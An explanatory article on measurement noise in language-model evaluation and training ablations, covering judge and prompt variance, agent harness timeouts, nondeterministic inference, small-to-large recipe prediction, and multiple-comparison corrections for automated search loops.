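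Messing found that the usual standard errors in a safety test and a test of political labeling were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the correct error bars were about two to three times as wide. The safety test used three judges and 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Three judges are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but with any one judge left out, the judge-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance.

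Adding questions makes the usual interval less reliable, because it shrinks around the score that one particular judge and prompt would give. Suppose the choice of judge and prompt shifts a score near 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The usual interval leaves this shift out:

| Questions | Usual standard error (points) | Correct standard error (points) | Actual coverage of the usual 95% interval |
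|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 93% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 87% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 37% |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. With one judge and one prompt, the 95% interval contained the "true" value reasonably often at 100 matches, but only 78% of the time at 2,000. The "true" value was the average over three judges and five prompts, so these results measure agreement with the panel of judges, not with the human voters.

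Adding judges is usually a better use of money than adding repeats. On the safety test, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using the same three judges with five prompts and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as using a single judge and prompt, but reduced the standard error by only a further 5%.

These figures apply to a single model's score. In a comparison, the risk is that a judge favors one model's style, which Messing's framework does not yet measure. The team can check for this by having each judge grade both models' saved answers and calculating the gap between the models' scores for each judge. The choice of judge may hardly matter for short factual answers. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge on ARC-Challenge, no model's average changed by more than 0.8 points.

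Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, so someone also has to compare a sample of verdicts with human ones. Khoeurn and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on only 45 of 80 decisions about whether a system had properly refused an unanswerable question, while a simple rule based on key phrases and answer length agreed on 67. Irrelevant material also affected the judge's scores. When it graded the same 100 answers with and without a record of the system's final self-check, five scored higher with the record.

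### Time limits and agent software

Agents add another source of set-up noise, the *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs its steps. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Some harnesses suited some models better than others, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the effect is independent for each model, it adds a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points, to the gap between two models that share a harness. The leaderboard's error bars cover only repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also included variation across tasks and harnesses, no pair was clearly separated.

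Time limits may explain much of the harness effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that timeouts ended more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, with a share of 18% under one harness and 68% under another. With up to 32 times the original time, few timeouts remained except for small models, and most of the difference between harnesses disappeared. Under a tight limit, a slow server can also turn a correct solution into a failure, so the score partly depends on how busy the server was.

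Terminal-Bench responded in version 4.0 by running its tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. A tight limit is still appropriate if speed is part of the claim, but the claim should then state the limit.

Faulty tasks can distort scores too. *Benchmarks as Software*, a shorter account of the same audit by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.96). However, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks after the repairs and overtook GPT 5.4, which gained almost nothing. Scores from different versions of an eval are therefore not comparable, and Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers to show what users must redo. A change in the first part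 means running the models again, a change in the second means regrading saved attempts, and a change in the third requires neither.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always give the same answer, the answers often differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. If two candidates for the next word are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may diverge.

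The same request can give different results because it lands in a different batch each time. Rounding alone would not cause this variation, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, because the same calculation on a batch of the same shape can give the same result every time. In models that send each word to a few specialized parts of the network, other users' requests can even affect which parts handle a word, according to *DiFR* (2025). Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size removes much of the variation, but only while the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same.

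The number format also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds models roughly five to eleven times less stable in BF16 than in FP16, another common 16-bit format that keeps more digits. Many of the resulting changes in wording are harmless, such as "that" in place of "the". But Messing cites the study as finding that accuracy can have a standard deviation of up to nine points at temperature zero, about as much as random sampling can cause on a 30-question test.

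Users of commercial models can't always control the sampling temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, which *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) confirmed by sending the same prompt twice. A log that records "temperature 0" therefore doesn't prove that the model used that setting.

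The same open model can differ between the companies that host it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences including lower numerical precision, shorter input limits and added safety filters. *Forty Questions* (2026) adds that some providers insert text before the user's message. It also cites a preregistered study in which identical requests to shared servers, repeated the next day, agreed at a rate of only 0.78. That figure measures agreement between individual outputs, and the average score may have changed much less.

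Repeats made close together can miss some of this variation. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, tested systems built on a commercial model on 120 visual puzzles. Separate runs had a spread of 1.86 solved puzzles, while the standard error estimated from repeats within a run was only 0.5 to 1.1. They used the larger figure to compare runs. For commercial models, *Belief-State Engine* (2026) suggests running both methods on the same day, requesting a fixed model version where available, sampling several answers, and repeating the experiment with an open model.

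### What to fix, average over and report

A team can't vary everything, and the right treatment of a choice depends on whether the claim is meant to hold beyond it. Messing averages over choices that stand for many equally good alternatives, such as wordings, and reports deliberate choices, such as temperature, alongside the score. To count as alternatives, wordings must keep the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. For a comparison like the team's, this leads to the following division:

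| Choice | Treatment | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Software, hardware, number format | Fix for both models | Versions used |
| Provider and model version | Fix, and alternate the two models on the same day | Provider, version and dates |
| Answer format and extraction | Fix, after reading a sample of answers marked wrong | Share of unreadable answers for each model |
| Prompt wording | Average over about five wordings | Range of the gap and any change of sign |
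| Judge | Average over three or more, and check a sample by hand | Gap under each judge |
| Harness and time limit | Fix with ample time, then repeat with a second harness | Gap under each harness and share of timeouts |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Fix at the values intended for use | Settings, and whether the model obeys them |

Averaging over prompts suits a claim about a model that many people will prompt in their own words. For a company building one product around one prompt, Mizrahi and colleagues suggest comparing each model under the prompt that suits it best. This choice can change the result. On one of their benchmarks, models based on Llama matched those based on Google's T5 under the best prompts but fell behind on average.

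The team should choose prompt wordings and graders before seeing which model they favor. It should drop a wording only for a fault, such as cut-off answers, that would rule the wording out whichever model it favored. If model B leads under some reasonable set-ups and trails under others, the team can still proceed with B, but it must name the set-ups in which B led if it claims that B is better.

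## Deciding whether a small-scale result will hold for a large model

Suppose the team repeats its runs, averages over prompts and finds that B is still ahead. That result compares two small models, but the team will use the winning recipe to train a much larger one. Developers routinely do this, and they almost never train a large model on the losing recipe too, so they don't find out whether the two recipes rank the same way at the larger scale.

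### How often small models pick the right recipe

To measure that, someone has to train large models on every recipe, including the bad ones. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of recipes that small models rank in the same order as large ones:

$$\text{Decision accuracy}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

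Here 𝒫 is the set of all pairs, *ŷ* is a recipe's score with the small model, *y* is its score with the large one, and 𝕀 is 1 if the signs match and 0 if they don't. Take three recipes with invented scores:

| Recipe | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 |
| B | 43 | 66 |
| C | 45 | 64 |

The small models correctly rank B and C above A but wrongly rank C above B. Decision accuracy is therefore two pairs out of three, or 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A team that trusted the small models would pick C and score 2 points lower than with B. If B's large model had scored 80, the gap would be 16 points, but decision accuracy would still be 67%, because it doesn't depend on the size of a mistake.

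For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to measure decision accuracy for training data. They used 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds, though only the largest models completed all three runs. The datasets included well-known web collections and versions of them that were filtered, mixed or deduplicated differently. They ranked the datasets by the 1-billion-weight models' average score on ten multiple-choice evals, over three seeds, and treated that ranking as correct.

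Ranking the recipes by the results of models with 150 million weights put about 80% of the pairs in the correct order. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, and every model was trained on 100 tokens per weight, so each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one. Screening all 25 recipes with small models therefore took about half as much compute as one large run.

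Even a perfect method would not reliably reach 100%, because the large models' scores are noisy too. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations between seeds of up to 2 points at the largest size. The difference between two three-seed averages can therefore have a standard error of 1.6 points, so the order treated as correct for two similar recipes depends partly on luck.

A ranking at one size also can't predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow. A *scaling law*, a curve fitted to results at several sizes, could in principle do so. The usual version first predicts the loss *L* (how badly a model predicts text) from the compute *C*, and then predicts accuracy from the loss:

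$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E,\qquad \text{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

The other letters are constants that the developer fits separately for each recipe. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, and none led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same compute. One likely reason is that a small error in any of the seven constants can shift the prediction by more than the difference between two recipes.

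### Signal and noise in an eval

Decision accuracy varied widely between evals. ARC Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, gave usable rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models did little better than guessing. Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to identify the useful evals without training any large models. They define *signal* as the gap between the best and worst recipe, divided by the average score. *Noise* is the relative checkpoint spread that they use as a stand-in for seed noise:

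$$\text{Signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\text{SD}(\text{last } n \text{ checkpoints})\,/\,\text{mean}(\text{last } n \text{ checkpoints})}$$

If the scores of small models trained on different recipes range from 40 to 50 and average 45, the signal is 0.22. If one run's late checkpoints average 45 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the noise is 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

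Across evals, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal and noise each correlated only weakly with it. For example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had nearly the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but CommonsenseQA had more noise (0.010, compared with 0.004 for MMLU). Results from models with 150 million weights gave the correct ranking for 69% of pairs on CommonsenseQA and 89% on MMLU.

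Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and kept the one that correlated best, so the 0.79 is slightly inflated. The choice of measure made little difference, because the relative standard deviation of the recipes' scores correlated almost as well. A team with only a few recipes should be careful about using the gap between the best and worst scores, because one terrible recipe can produce a high signal on an eval that can't separate the good ones.

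More questions don't guarantee a better ratio. A random 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gave higher decision accuracy than all 14,000 in MMLU. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 machine-written questions, was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy. Some evals gained little from adding questions beyond about 1,000, as expected once variation in training outweighs question noise.

Heineman and colleagues compare small and large models on the same eval, so their result means that small models' ARC Easy scores predict large models' ARC Easy scores especially well. Before using ARC Easy in place of MMLU, a team that cares about university-level knowledge would still have to show that the same recipes do well on both.

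The best eval also depends on model size. On a 500-question version of MATH, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.9 for models with about 1.5 billion weights to 4.5 at 7 billion. On HellaSwag, it fell from 40 at 1.5 billion to 8 at 32 billion. The signal at these sizes reflects differences between developers' published models rather than between rival recipes, so the figures are only a rough guide for ablations.

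Madaan and colleagues define "signal-to-noise ratio" differently, as the average score divided by seed noise. By that definition, MMLU scored by probability had a ratio of 348, even though the models scored close to chance. A high ratio of this kind shows that a score varies little between seeds, but not that it can distinguish two recipes.

### Getting more from a small comparison

A small model may solve none of the problems in a hard eval, whichever recipe it was trained on. It still assigns some probability to the correct answer, and that probability can differ between recipes. *Bits per byte* is a common way to score it:

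$$\text{Bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 p(\text{correct answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

Lower is better. Heineman and colleagues compared this measure with each eval's usual score, using models with 150 million weights to predict the order at 1 billion:

| Eval | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 89% | 92% |
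| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 74% | 96% |
| MATH | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69% | 66% |

On MATH and GSM8K, where the gains look the most impressive, the large models were also ranked by bits per byte. The 90% therefore means that small models predict which large model will give correct solutions a higher probability, not which one will solve more problems.

Magnusson and colleagues used the stricter test of whether probability scores from small models predict the accuracy of large ones. Using these scores instead of small-model accuracy raised decision accuracy on two programming evals from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics evals, decision accuracy stayed near chance, and it passed 80% only when they also ranked the large models by probability. For a team testing extra mathematics data, this means that neither accuracy nor probability scores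 from small models at this scale predicted which recipe would solve more problems on these evals.

Probability scores are most useful when the small model is much smaller than the target. Magnusson and colleagues found that once a small run used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute, accuracy tended to predict the large model's results better than the plain probability of the correct answer did.

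In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) score a small model on a complete worked solution written by a stronger model. Their best measure for this task is how often the solution's next token is among the small model's five most probable choices, with common tokens counting more. On the *DataDecide* models, this measure reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Ranking by eval accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same decision accuracy.

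The 85% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues picked the measure from a library of 80 after seeing how well each one worked. In a separate test, which ranked finished models on reasoning evals, the best single measure had a rank correlation of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, and 0.54 when they chose it using other evals. No single measure was best everywhere. The data-selection test covered only multiple-choice evals and a target model with 1 billion weights.

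Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints can also help, and it takes less compute. Heineman and colleagues averaged scores from the last five checkpoints of both the small and large models, which raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 evals from 68.9% to 71.3%. A team that hasn't yet trained the large model can average only the small models' scores, but that alone gave 1.8 of the 2.4 points. Gains on individual evals were below 2 points, and a few results got slightly worse.

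Dropping noisy parts of an eval can help too. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suspect that noisy subjects contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 noisiest by this ratio. About seven would be expected by chance, so the evidence is weak. A team that drops subjects should choose them using earlier runs. Otherwise, it could drop the subjects on which its preferred recipe does badly.

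The answer format matters most when a model is close to guessing. Completion-style MMLU, which raised the scores of the ten 7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained, leaves the options out of the prompt and counts the one whose text the model finds most probable as its answer. It also made the scores rise much more steadily during training than the standard format, which asks for a letter:

| | Standard MMLU | Completion-style MMLU |
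|---|---|---|
| Final score (guessing gives 25%) | 25.9% | 37.5% |
| Seed noise, averaged over training | 0.57 points | 0.22 points |
| Agreement between score and training time (1 = steady rise) | 0.09 | 0.95 |

But the completion format isn't better for every model. In a 13B model that Madaan and colleagues trained for longer, the standard score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook the completion score. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the completion format.

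Scores in the completion and standard formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. Those models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the correlation doesn't show that two similar recipes would rank the same way in both formats. A sensible rule is to use the completion format until the baseline scores clearly above 25% in the standard format.

### Learning rates that reverse the order

More seeds and better scoring reduce noise, but they don't help when a small comparison's result is stable yet depends on an arbitrary setting. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (This is a different Wang from the one who measured question and answer noise.) They trained models with 125 million weights on DCLM, a collection of web text, and on a version of it that excluded more documents with repeated phrases.

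At one ordinary learning rate, DCLM gave a lower loss and a higher average score on five evals than the stricter version, but at a slightly higher learning rate the stricter version did better on both measures. Each setting had three seeds. More seeds would only have increased confidence in the ranking at whichever learning rate was used.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

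$$\Delta\ell\approx-\eta a+\frac{\eta^2}{2}b$$

where *a* measures how well the training data point the model toward a lower held-out loss, and *b* measures the penalty for overshooting. Suppose one recipe has *a* = 10 and *b* = 100, and another has *a* = 9 and *b* = 40. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.095 and the second by 0.088. At 0.05, the first lowers it by 0.375 and the second by 0.400, so the order reverses.

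Ablations normally hold the learning rate fixed, but developers usually tune it again for the large run. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that each recipe should be compared at its own best settings. *DataDecide* set the learning rate by the same rule for every recipe, so its 80% figure may not apply to a developer who tunes the rate for each one.

To test this, Wang and colleagues built 23 data recipes that varied in sources, quality filters and removal of repeated text. They trained small models with 70 to 125 million weights and large ones with 774 million or 1 billion. For each recipe, they tuned the large model over a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

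With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small models and tuned large ones was below 0.75. Training the small models with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, about 10 to 100 times lower than usual, almost eliminated the overshooting term and raised the correlation above 0.92. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, decision accuracy rose from at most 78% to at least 88%.

They also measured how much a wrong choice raises the loss, which decision accuracy leaves out. A team that took only the top few recipes from small models with standard learning rates could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available. With tiny learning rates, the gap was consistently smaller. The rankings also varied less between seeds and settled early. After 27% of training, the rank correlation was already above 0.95 for one of the small models.

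The evidence for this remedy has limits. The largest target model had 1 billion weights, and every model saw its data only once, in no special order, whereas developers often repeat good data or save it for the end. The mathematical proof covers only a much simpler kind of model. The main measure was loss on the Pile, a public collection of text, and ten of the 23 recipes were versions of the Pile itself. This may favor the remedy, because a run with a tiny learning rate mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text. However, the rankings on most of the ordinary evals also improved.

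This method is also meant for comparing data, so a team can't use it to choose a learning rate. A model trained this way learns too slowly to show what a finished model could do. If the budget allows, trying three or four ordinary learning rates for each recipe is a useful check. Winning at only one of them is not enough to justify a large run.

### What more runs can't establish

König and colleagues separate four ways in which an experiment can be valid, using terms from the social sciences. For the team's comparison they come to this:

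| Type of validity | Question for the team | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is B's lead more than noise? | More runs and more questions |
| Internal | Did the added mathematics cause the lead? | Changing nothing else |
| External | Does the lead hold for larger models and other settings? | Larger runs, with settings tuned for each recipe |
| Construct | Do the change and the score represent what the team wants to know about? | Checking any substitute against the real thing |

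Small training runs do well on the first two kinds of validity because a team can easily repeat them and control what changes. Their main weakness is external validity, and König and colleagues stress that no number of small runs can settle it. Replacing accuracy with bits per byte also raises a question about construct validity, as the mathematics evals showed.

Repeating the small comparison improves the team's choice only up to a limit. Suppose B is truly 2 points better at the small size, and the true order at that size carries over to the large model 85% of the time. With a standard error of 4.1 points, the small comparison favors B 69% of the time. The team then picks the better recipe for the large model in 63% of cases, including those where the small comparison gets the order wrong but the true order reverses at the large size. Reducing the standard error to 1 point raises this to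 83%. Unlimited repetition would raise it only to 85%.

For a new kind of change, there is no published figure like that 85%. Small-scale predictions have the best record when they forecast loss for a single recipe as it is scaled up. König and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the same work found that its scaling laws changed when the training data changed, and the team is changing its training data. And if an ability appears only above a certain size, the team can't use models below that size to find out which recipe will produce it.

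The team can partly test whether B's lead will hold at full size by training both recipes at two larger sizes. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, doubling the weights takes four times the compute, and quadrupling them takes sixteen times. If B's lead shrinks at each step by more than noise can explain, the team should expect little from it at full size. If the lead holds, B is probably the better choice, but the team has shown an advantage only at the sizes it trained.

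## Choosing among many candidate changes

The team has so far tested one change to its recipe, but most teams try dozens and keep the one that scores highest. The highest of many scores is usually inflated by luck. Suppose the team trains 20 altered recipes once each and scores them on a longer eval, where seed noise is 0.8 points. Even if none of the changes has any effect, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.5 points above the true mean on average.

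That figure comes from a standard formula, which Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, apply to automated research. For *J* independent scores with the same true mean μ and bell-shaped noise of standard deviation *s*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]=\mu+s\,c_J$$

where *c*<sub>J</sub> is the average of the largest of *J* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table applies this to the team's seed noise. Against a baseline whose average the team knows well, one new run would normally need a lead of 1.96 × 0.8, or 1.6 points.

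| Useless changes tried | Average lead of the best one (points) | Chance that at least one leads by 1.6 points | Lead required after a Bonferroni correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 92% | 2.8 |

### What corrections and confirmation cost

The *Bonferroni correction* in the last column divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 changes, each has to reach *p* < 0.0025 instead of *p* < 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The correction also lowers power. With one run per recipe, the smallest true gain the team can detect with 80% power rises from 2.2 points to 3.1. To get back to 2.2 points, the team would need about 1.9 times as many runs of every recipe, or 38 runs instead of 20.

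Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is never stricter. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, accepting changes until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average at most 5% of the accepted changes are useless. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most *k* × 0.05/20, and accepts the *k* changes with the smallest *p*-values. If the four smallest values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm accept one change and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore suits a team drawing up a shortlist to retest.

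All three methods need a complete count of the comparisons, including changes the team abandoned halfway. If the team would have accepted a win on any of five evals, the count has to include all five.

Retraining the winner with fresh seeds usually takes less compute. Four new runs add 20% to the 20 search runs, and their average has a standard error of 0.4 points. Since the team makes only one comparison, it needs no correction, and the required lead is 0.8 points. A true gain of 1.1 points would meet that threshold 80% of the time. The team has to leave the original winning run out of the average, because the luck that helped it win would inflate the result by 0.3 points. Retraining only the winner can also miss a good change that had an unlucky first run. To guard against that, the team can retrain the top three, which takes 12 runs and requires a correction for three comparisons.

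Retraining with new seeds doesn't remove the luck in which questions the evaluation includes, so the team also needs to reserve some questions that play no part in the search. Reserving half of 2,000 questions increases the noise from the choice of questions during the search by about 40%. The reserved questions also lose their value if the team repeatedly tests on them and changes its recipes in response.

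### Automated loops that keep or discard edits

AI agents now run this kind of search by themselves. An agent edits the training code, trains for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Since each edit builds on the ones already kept, comparisons can number in the thousands. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) point out that if a check compares one run with the edit to one run without it, and requires no minimum improvement, it accepts a useless change half the time. In their training runs, such a check accepted a renamed variable, which cannot affect the result, in 8 of 20 tries.

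Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, built a team of agents with a stricter rule. (This is a different Gao from the one who tested web addresses in training text.) They call the best version so far the champion, and warn of "champion pollution": a false improvement becomes the baseline for every later comparison. If Δ is a candidate's lead over the champion and σ the seed noise, the rule is:

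- accept the candidate if Δ is above 2σ;
- if Δ is between 0 and 2σ, train it again with a second seed and accept it only if both runs beat the champion;
- reject it if Δ is 0 or below.

The agents estimate σ from these repeat runs once they have three pairs, and stop updating the estimate after five. This makes separate calibration runs unnecessary, but with five pairs the true noise could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.4 times the estimate.

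How lenient the rule is can be calculated, if one assumes that the champion's recorded score equals its true average:

| True effect of the edit | Accepted by "any higher score" | Accepted by the two-step rule | Accepted by "above 2σ only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse by σ | 16% | 3% | 0.1% |
| None | 50% | 26% | 2% |
| Better by σ | 84% | 73% | 16% |
| Better by 2σ | 98% | 97% | 50% |

The second run reduces the share of useless edits accepted from half to a quarter while keeping most of the real improvements. It requires about one extra run for every two useless edits.

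Gao, Fang and Zitnik tested the system on a small language model that trains in five minutes on one GPU. The score is bits per byte on held-out text (lower is better), and the seed noise was about 0.0007. In three runs that started from the original code, the agents accepted about 10% of their experiments. That is well below the 26% expected if the edits had no effect, so most edits probably made the model worse, unless the champions' recorded scores were lucky and therefore hard to beat.

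In another test, the system started from an already improved champion and accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, lowering the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730. A single agent starting from the same point accepted none in 100. One of the seven changes was a recalibration of the champion against the noise floor, not a new training idea. The total gain is still hard to attribute to seed variation, because the best of 93 runs with no real improvement would beat the true average by only about 0.0017, about a third of the reported 0.0047. But the system used the same held-out text throughout, and repeating seeds doesn't correct for that.

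Other loops accept weak evidence during the search and check the result afterwards. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a candidate replaces the current agent software if it passes at least three more trial episodes and has no more unsafe ones. A useless candidate meets the three-episode margin about 28% of the time. The researchers chose this margin deliberately because it only affects what the search keeps, and all the paper's claims rest on separate tasks. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) let an agent search using single runs. They then retrain the best configuration with fresh seeds, compare its gain with measured seed noise, and remove the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter.

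Removing components after a search can improve performance. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours, to cut the number of steps a small language model needs to reach a target loss. The agents kept adding components and spent only about 5% of the runs on removing them. The most thorough round of pruning, which also retuned some settings, saved about 20 steps by removing harmful components. The final result was 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human record, so that round accounted for about a third of the lead.

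A stricter rule can also halt a search. *ScienceClaw* (2026) analyzes edits that can each affect two test episodes. A useless edit improves each episode with probability *p* and worsens it with the same probability. A rule that accepts edits with more improvements than setbacks accepts a useless edit with probability 2*p* − 3*p*². Requiring both episodes to improve reduces this to *p*². At *p* = 0.1, the false acceptance rate falls from 17% to 1%, but the stricter rule also rejects every real improvement that helps in only one episode.

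### Reusing one benchmark for 200 rounds

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how many false improvements a loop accepts when it keeps using the same eval. It separates three causes: picking the best of several candidates in a round favors lucky ones, testing over many rounds makes a false improvement more likely, and later candidates respond to earlier results on the same questions. Ordinary corrections cover the first two causes but not the third, because they assume that candidates don't depend on earlier results.

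In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight edits per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each rule for accepting edits ran 30 times. A separate set of 50,000 examples, which no rule could use, showed whether an accepted edit had really helped. The results for an eval of 2,000 examples were:

| Rule for accepting an edit | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Real gain (points) | Overstatement of the gain on the reused eval (points) |
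|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Each candidate tested at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni over 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE, their own method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Under the first rule, 19% of the accepted edits were false acceptances, and the worst rule tested reached 20.7%. A larger eval didn't help much. With 10,000 examples, the first rule still made 71 false acceptances, probably because the loop kept trying edits whose true effects were close to zero. Bonferroni now gave up much less improvement, with a real gain of 6.90 points.

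REUSE restricts what the proposing model learns about the eval. It hears only which candidate, if any, was accepted, and never sees a score or a missed question. The eval can then influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions, and there are a limited number of possible lists. REUSE corrects for all of them. With an overall error rate α and *K* candidates per round, a comparison in round *t*, after *p* acceptances, gets the error budget

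$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

With α at 5% and eight candidates, each comparison in the first round has an error budget of 0.16%, about 50 times the 0.003% that Bonferroni allows. By round 50, after three acceptances, the budget is about 10⁻¹⁴, which requires a lead of more than seven standard errors. The method therefore accepts large early gains and little afterwards. That worked well in this experiment, where 7 points of improvement were available, but a search for tenths of a point in a mature recipe would probably stall.

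A team using REUSE also needs a separate set of development questions for the proposing model to learn from. If a candidate is a newly trained model, the guarantee covers only that checkpoint and does not extend to the training recipe.

### Lucky code for an ordinary idea

An agent can also be lucky in how it writes the code. Ning and colleagues had agents implement each of several ideas many times from a fixed description. Each idea was meant to improve a classifier of tabular data, for example by filtering out some of its inputs. The full audit covers 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks. In a planned secondary comparison on 18 tasks, they scored five programs for each of four ideas on one part of the data. They picked the idea with the best average, then its best program, and scored that program on another part of the data alongside 12 newly written programs for the same idea.

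| Average gain over the baseline (accuracy points) | Agents with few steps | Agents with a full coding session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Selected program, on other data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on other data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A team that keeps the selected code can expect the gain in the second row. If the team reports that the idea works, others who write their own implementation should expect the gain in the third row. These two rows differ by 0.38 points for the first kind of agent (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 for the second (0.05 to 1.12). Part of the drop from the first row to the second may be due to a change in the amount of training data.

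A few tasks account for most of the difference, and the median differences are only 0.03 and 0.02 points. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that followed the description faithfully, the difference for full coding sessions was 0.33 points, but it fell to 0.01 without one task. Their four primary tests compared ways of choosing an idea, such as by the score of one program or the average score of five, and found no significant difference (adjusted *p* of at least 0.56). The audit is therefore better evidence that a selected program's score overstates the quality of its idea than that testing more programs per idea leads to better choices.

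The training seed affected accuracy less than the code did. Between 69% and 83% of the programs that ran completely had the same accuracy with all three seeds. Ning and colleagues estimate that a second seed is more useful than a second program only if writing a program takes at least 9.5 to 13 times as long as training it once. Training a large language model takes longer than writing the code, so the case for trying new programs would be even stronger if seed noise were equally small. The earlier measurements don't support that assumption.

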